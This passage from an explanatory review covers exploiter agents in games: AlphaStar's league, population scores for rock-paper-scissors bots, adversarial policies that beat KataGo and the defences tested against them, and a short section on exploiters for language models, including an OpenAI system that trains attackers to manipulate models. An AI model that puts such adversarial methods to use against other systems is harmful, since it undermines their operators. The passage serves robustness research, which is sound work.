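Exploiters improved both the Elo ratings and the population scores. The Elo gains may be slightly inflated, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and only the last league had trained against agents of that type. The population scores cover the exploiters as well as the main agents, so they do not measure how robust a main agent is on its own.

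A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. It also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest first | 1273 | 70% |
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
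| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best method, so Elo alone would have shown almost no difference between them. But self-play produced agents that typically lost to at least one of their own earlier versions, while the best method's agents won 71% of such games.

In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three players that included at least one exploiter, with each player beating the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Part of the difference arises because many more sets of three include an exploiter than don't. But even if main agents made up only a tenth of the 900 players, they would form more than 117,000 sets of three, and fewer than one in 500 of those would be a cycle, compared with about one in 40 for the whole league. This fits the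 spinning-top account, in which cycles become rarer among the strongest agents.

AlphaStar then played people on StarCraft's public ladder, where it won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It used anonymous accounts so that opponents would treat it like any other player. The league had made AlphaStar harder for the league's exploiter agents to beat, but people on the ladder had no chance to study it and prepare a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not test whether people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

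A league also needs a lot of computing power to find varied strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league of five agents that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. Its agents kept improving, but within five days of training they had only a narrow range of strategies. Huang, Wu and colleagues later gave exploiters specific goals to pursue, and report that they were much better than AlphaStar's exploiters at finding weaknesses.

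### Two scores for rock-paper-scissors

StarCraft is too complicated for anyone to know how close an agent is to unexploitable play. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a game with a known equilibrium. An agent plays 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 hand-written programs, or bots, from competitions held around the year 2000. Some bots are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock, while others look for patterns in their opponent's earlier throws.

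Each agent gets two scores. Population return is its average wins minus losses per 1,000 throws, across all the bots. Within-population exploitability is the average amount it loses to the bot that does best against it. The benchmark ranks agents by the first score minus the second.

| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (bot) | 288 | 4 | 285 |
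| Iocaine Powder (bot) | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL (trained agent) | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Biopic (bot) | 196 | 37 | 160 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Phasenbott (bot) | 232 | 112 | 121 |
| Equal chances of each move | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

The scores can disagree because an agent has to depart from equal chances to beat a weak opponent, and a cleverer opponent may be able to predict the departure. Phasenbott wins more than Biopic on average but loses three times as much to its worst opponent. (Choosing each move with equal chances should have an exploitability of zero. The 9 in the table comes from luck, because taking the worst of 43 noisy averages picks out an unlucky one.)

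One learning method that shows the trade-off chooses moves according to how well they would have done in earlier throws. When it learned from all earlier throws together, it had a return of 63 and an exploitability of 22. Learning separately for each combination of moves in the last throw raised these to 168 and 48. Learning separately for each combination in the last two throws made the agent much easier for the best bots to exploit, raising its exploitability to 100, but gained it little against the other bots, raising its return only to 174.

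Subtracting exploitability from return gives equal weight to worst-case loss and average profit. Someone entering a tournament with many weak opponents might care more about return, while someone facing a single expert might care only about exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that other settings may need different weights. The return also depends on which bots are in the population.

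Trained opponents can also exploit the 43 bots more than the bots exploit each other. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot and recorded the largest win. These wins averaged 420 per 1,000 throws, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the population. Testing only against the fixed population therefore missed about a quarter of the weakness that training found. Both figures are lower bounds on how much the bots can be exploited.

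PopRL, the best trained agent, came close to the top two bots after training against a copy of itself and all 43 bots, the same ones used to test it. When the researchers trained a simpler version on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, its return fell from about 220 to between 120 and 130. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had no training on the game and predicted the opponent's next move from the record of play.

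### Beating a superhuman Go program

Games against a fixed population of opponents may not reveal a program's weaknesses, even if the program is far stronger than any human player. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat it almost every time.

The exploiter started as a randomly initialised network and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, rather than from both sides' moves as in ordinary self-play, because it was being trained to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but had no access to its weights.

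A random player would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. The training therefore started with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the exploiter won often enough. Later stages let KataGo search further ahead.

The first exploiter took advantage of how games end under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers added a simple rule to KataGo that blocked this trick, and the exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second exploiter against the patched version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It learned to steer games into a type of position that KataGo badly misjudges, and it also beat the unpatched KataGo.

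| Positions KataGo examined per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so search is not a practical defence. The last two figures are each based on only 50 games and have margins of error of about 12 points.

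The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. The results in this cycle are far too lopsided to be due to luck.

An average win rate barely changes when such an opponent is added. If KataGo wins 99% of its games against each of 50 ordinary opponents, adding an exploiter that holds it to 3% lowers its average only to 97%. Nash averaging gives the exploiter far more influence. In a pool of KataGo, the exploiter and one amateur, it rates all three equally. Neither method shows that KataGo beats nearly every opponent but has one severe weakness.

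Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another superhuman program, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the exploiter's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate project that trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. That opponent won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy examined 800 positions per move.

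### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting 0.08% of its training games to start from positions that show the weakness. The original exploiter soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an exploiter and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new exploiters against each defended program.

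| Defence | New exploiter's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Extra training positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences probably helped, since the original exploiter had won 82% of games against an undefended KataGo that searched much further. But 42% is a very high win rate for an exploiter that relies on one trick. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original. People can easily see how to defend against all of them, but the defended programs learned to handle only particular versions.

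The nine-round experiment shows that good results against known opponents can make a program look more secure than it is. With a moderate amount of search, the final program beat every exploiter from the earlier rounds in nearly all its games, but the next exploiter beat it after training with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the program.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They suggest that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, and that methods such as policy-space response oracles could help, but nobody has yet shown this for Go.

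### Exploiters for language models

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 trains opponents against frozen language models in games like the Game Arena's. The Arena's ratings come from games among the entrants, so they measure how the models do against each other, not how they would do against an opponent trained specifically to exploit them.

Several projects use language models to build opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model replaces the training step in policy-space response oracles by reading the rules and the opposing strategies' code, then writing a program intended to beat them. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), a model is given a summary of the opponent's past strategies and writes a counter-strategy in words. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps a population of programs written by a language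 model and adds a new one only if it wins more than 60% of its games against the existing members. These methods could produce exploiters with little compute, and people can read the strategies, which is hard to do with a neural network. But they do not measure how exploitable a leaderboard model is.

The closest results concern simple games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested people and language models at rock-paper-scissors against bots that adapt to their opponent. The two hardest bots exploited people and the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B, both of which did worse than random play would have. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 did slightly better than random play, but this is weak evidence that these two models are hard to exploit, because nobody had trained the bots against them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one language model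 to take advantage of another in small repeated games, but the target keeps learning, so the paper does not measure how exploitable a frozen agent is.

Outside board and card games, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains attackers to manipulate language models. OpenAI has used earlier versions in training each of its production models since GPT-5.2.

Cost is probably one reason for the gap. If the target model accounts for half of the roughly $35 cost of a Game Arena poker match, 100,000 practice matches would cost about $1.75 million, more than all the games behind the November leaderboard cost. It may be cheaper to search for situations that an agent handles badly than to train an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search method, which works with any type of agent. The method can find these situations, but an opponent would still have to steer a game into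 them.

### How much a worst case matters

One objection to exploiters is that they are unrealistic. The Go exploiter played a huge number of games against a frozen copy of its target and could query the target's network at will. Few real opponents have that access, so a developer who wants to know how a program will do against ordinary players should test it against them.

That is reasonable for predicting results in a fixed pool, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the exploiter, because anyone can download an open-source program and practise against it. The attack also worked against programs the exploiter had never played, and people could carry it out after only studying the exploiter's games. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness partly by a human standard, that a program should not make game-losing mistakes a person would avoid. KataGo fails to meet this standard even if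 few opponents ever try the attack.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on how much training the exploiter gets. Formal exploitability is not much use for comparing existing Go programs, because a perfect player would probably beat any of them in nearly every game, and they would all score close to the maximum. The programs do differ in how hard it is to find a way to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computing power an attacker needs, and how quickly additional search by the target overcomes the attack.

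These questions can have quite different answers for the same program. After the nine rounds of defence, a new exploiter trained with less than 5% of the final program's training budget beat it in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. When the program examined 4,096 positions, the exploiter won only 4%. Either win rate alone would be misleading, so an evaluator needs to report the win rate together with the exploiter's training budget and the number of positions the program examined per move.

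The exploiter's training also has to be limited, because an opponent with unlimited training could beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle as well as a high win rate. Amateurs beat their exploiter, so its wins over KataGo must come from a specific weakness in KataGo and not from greater skill.
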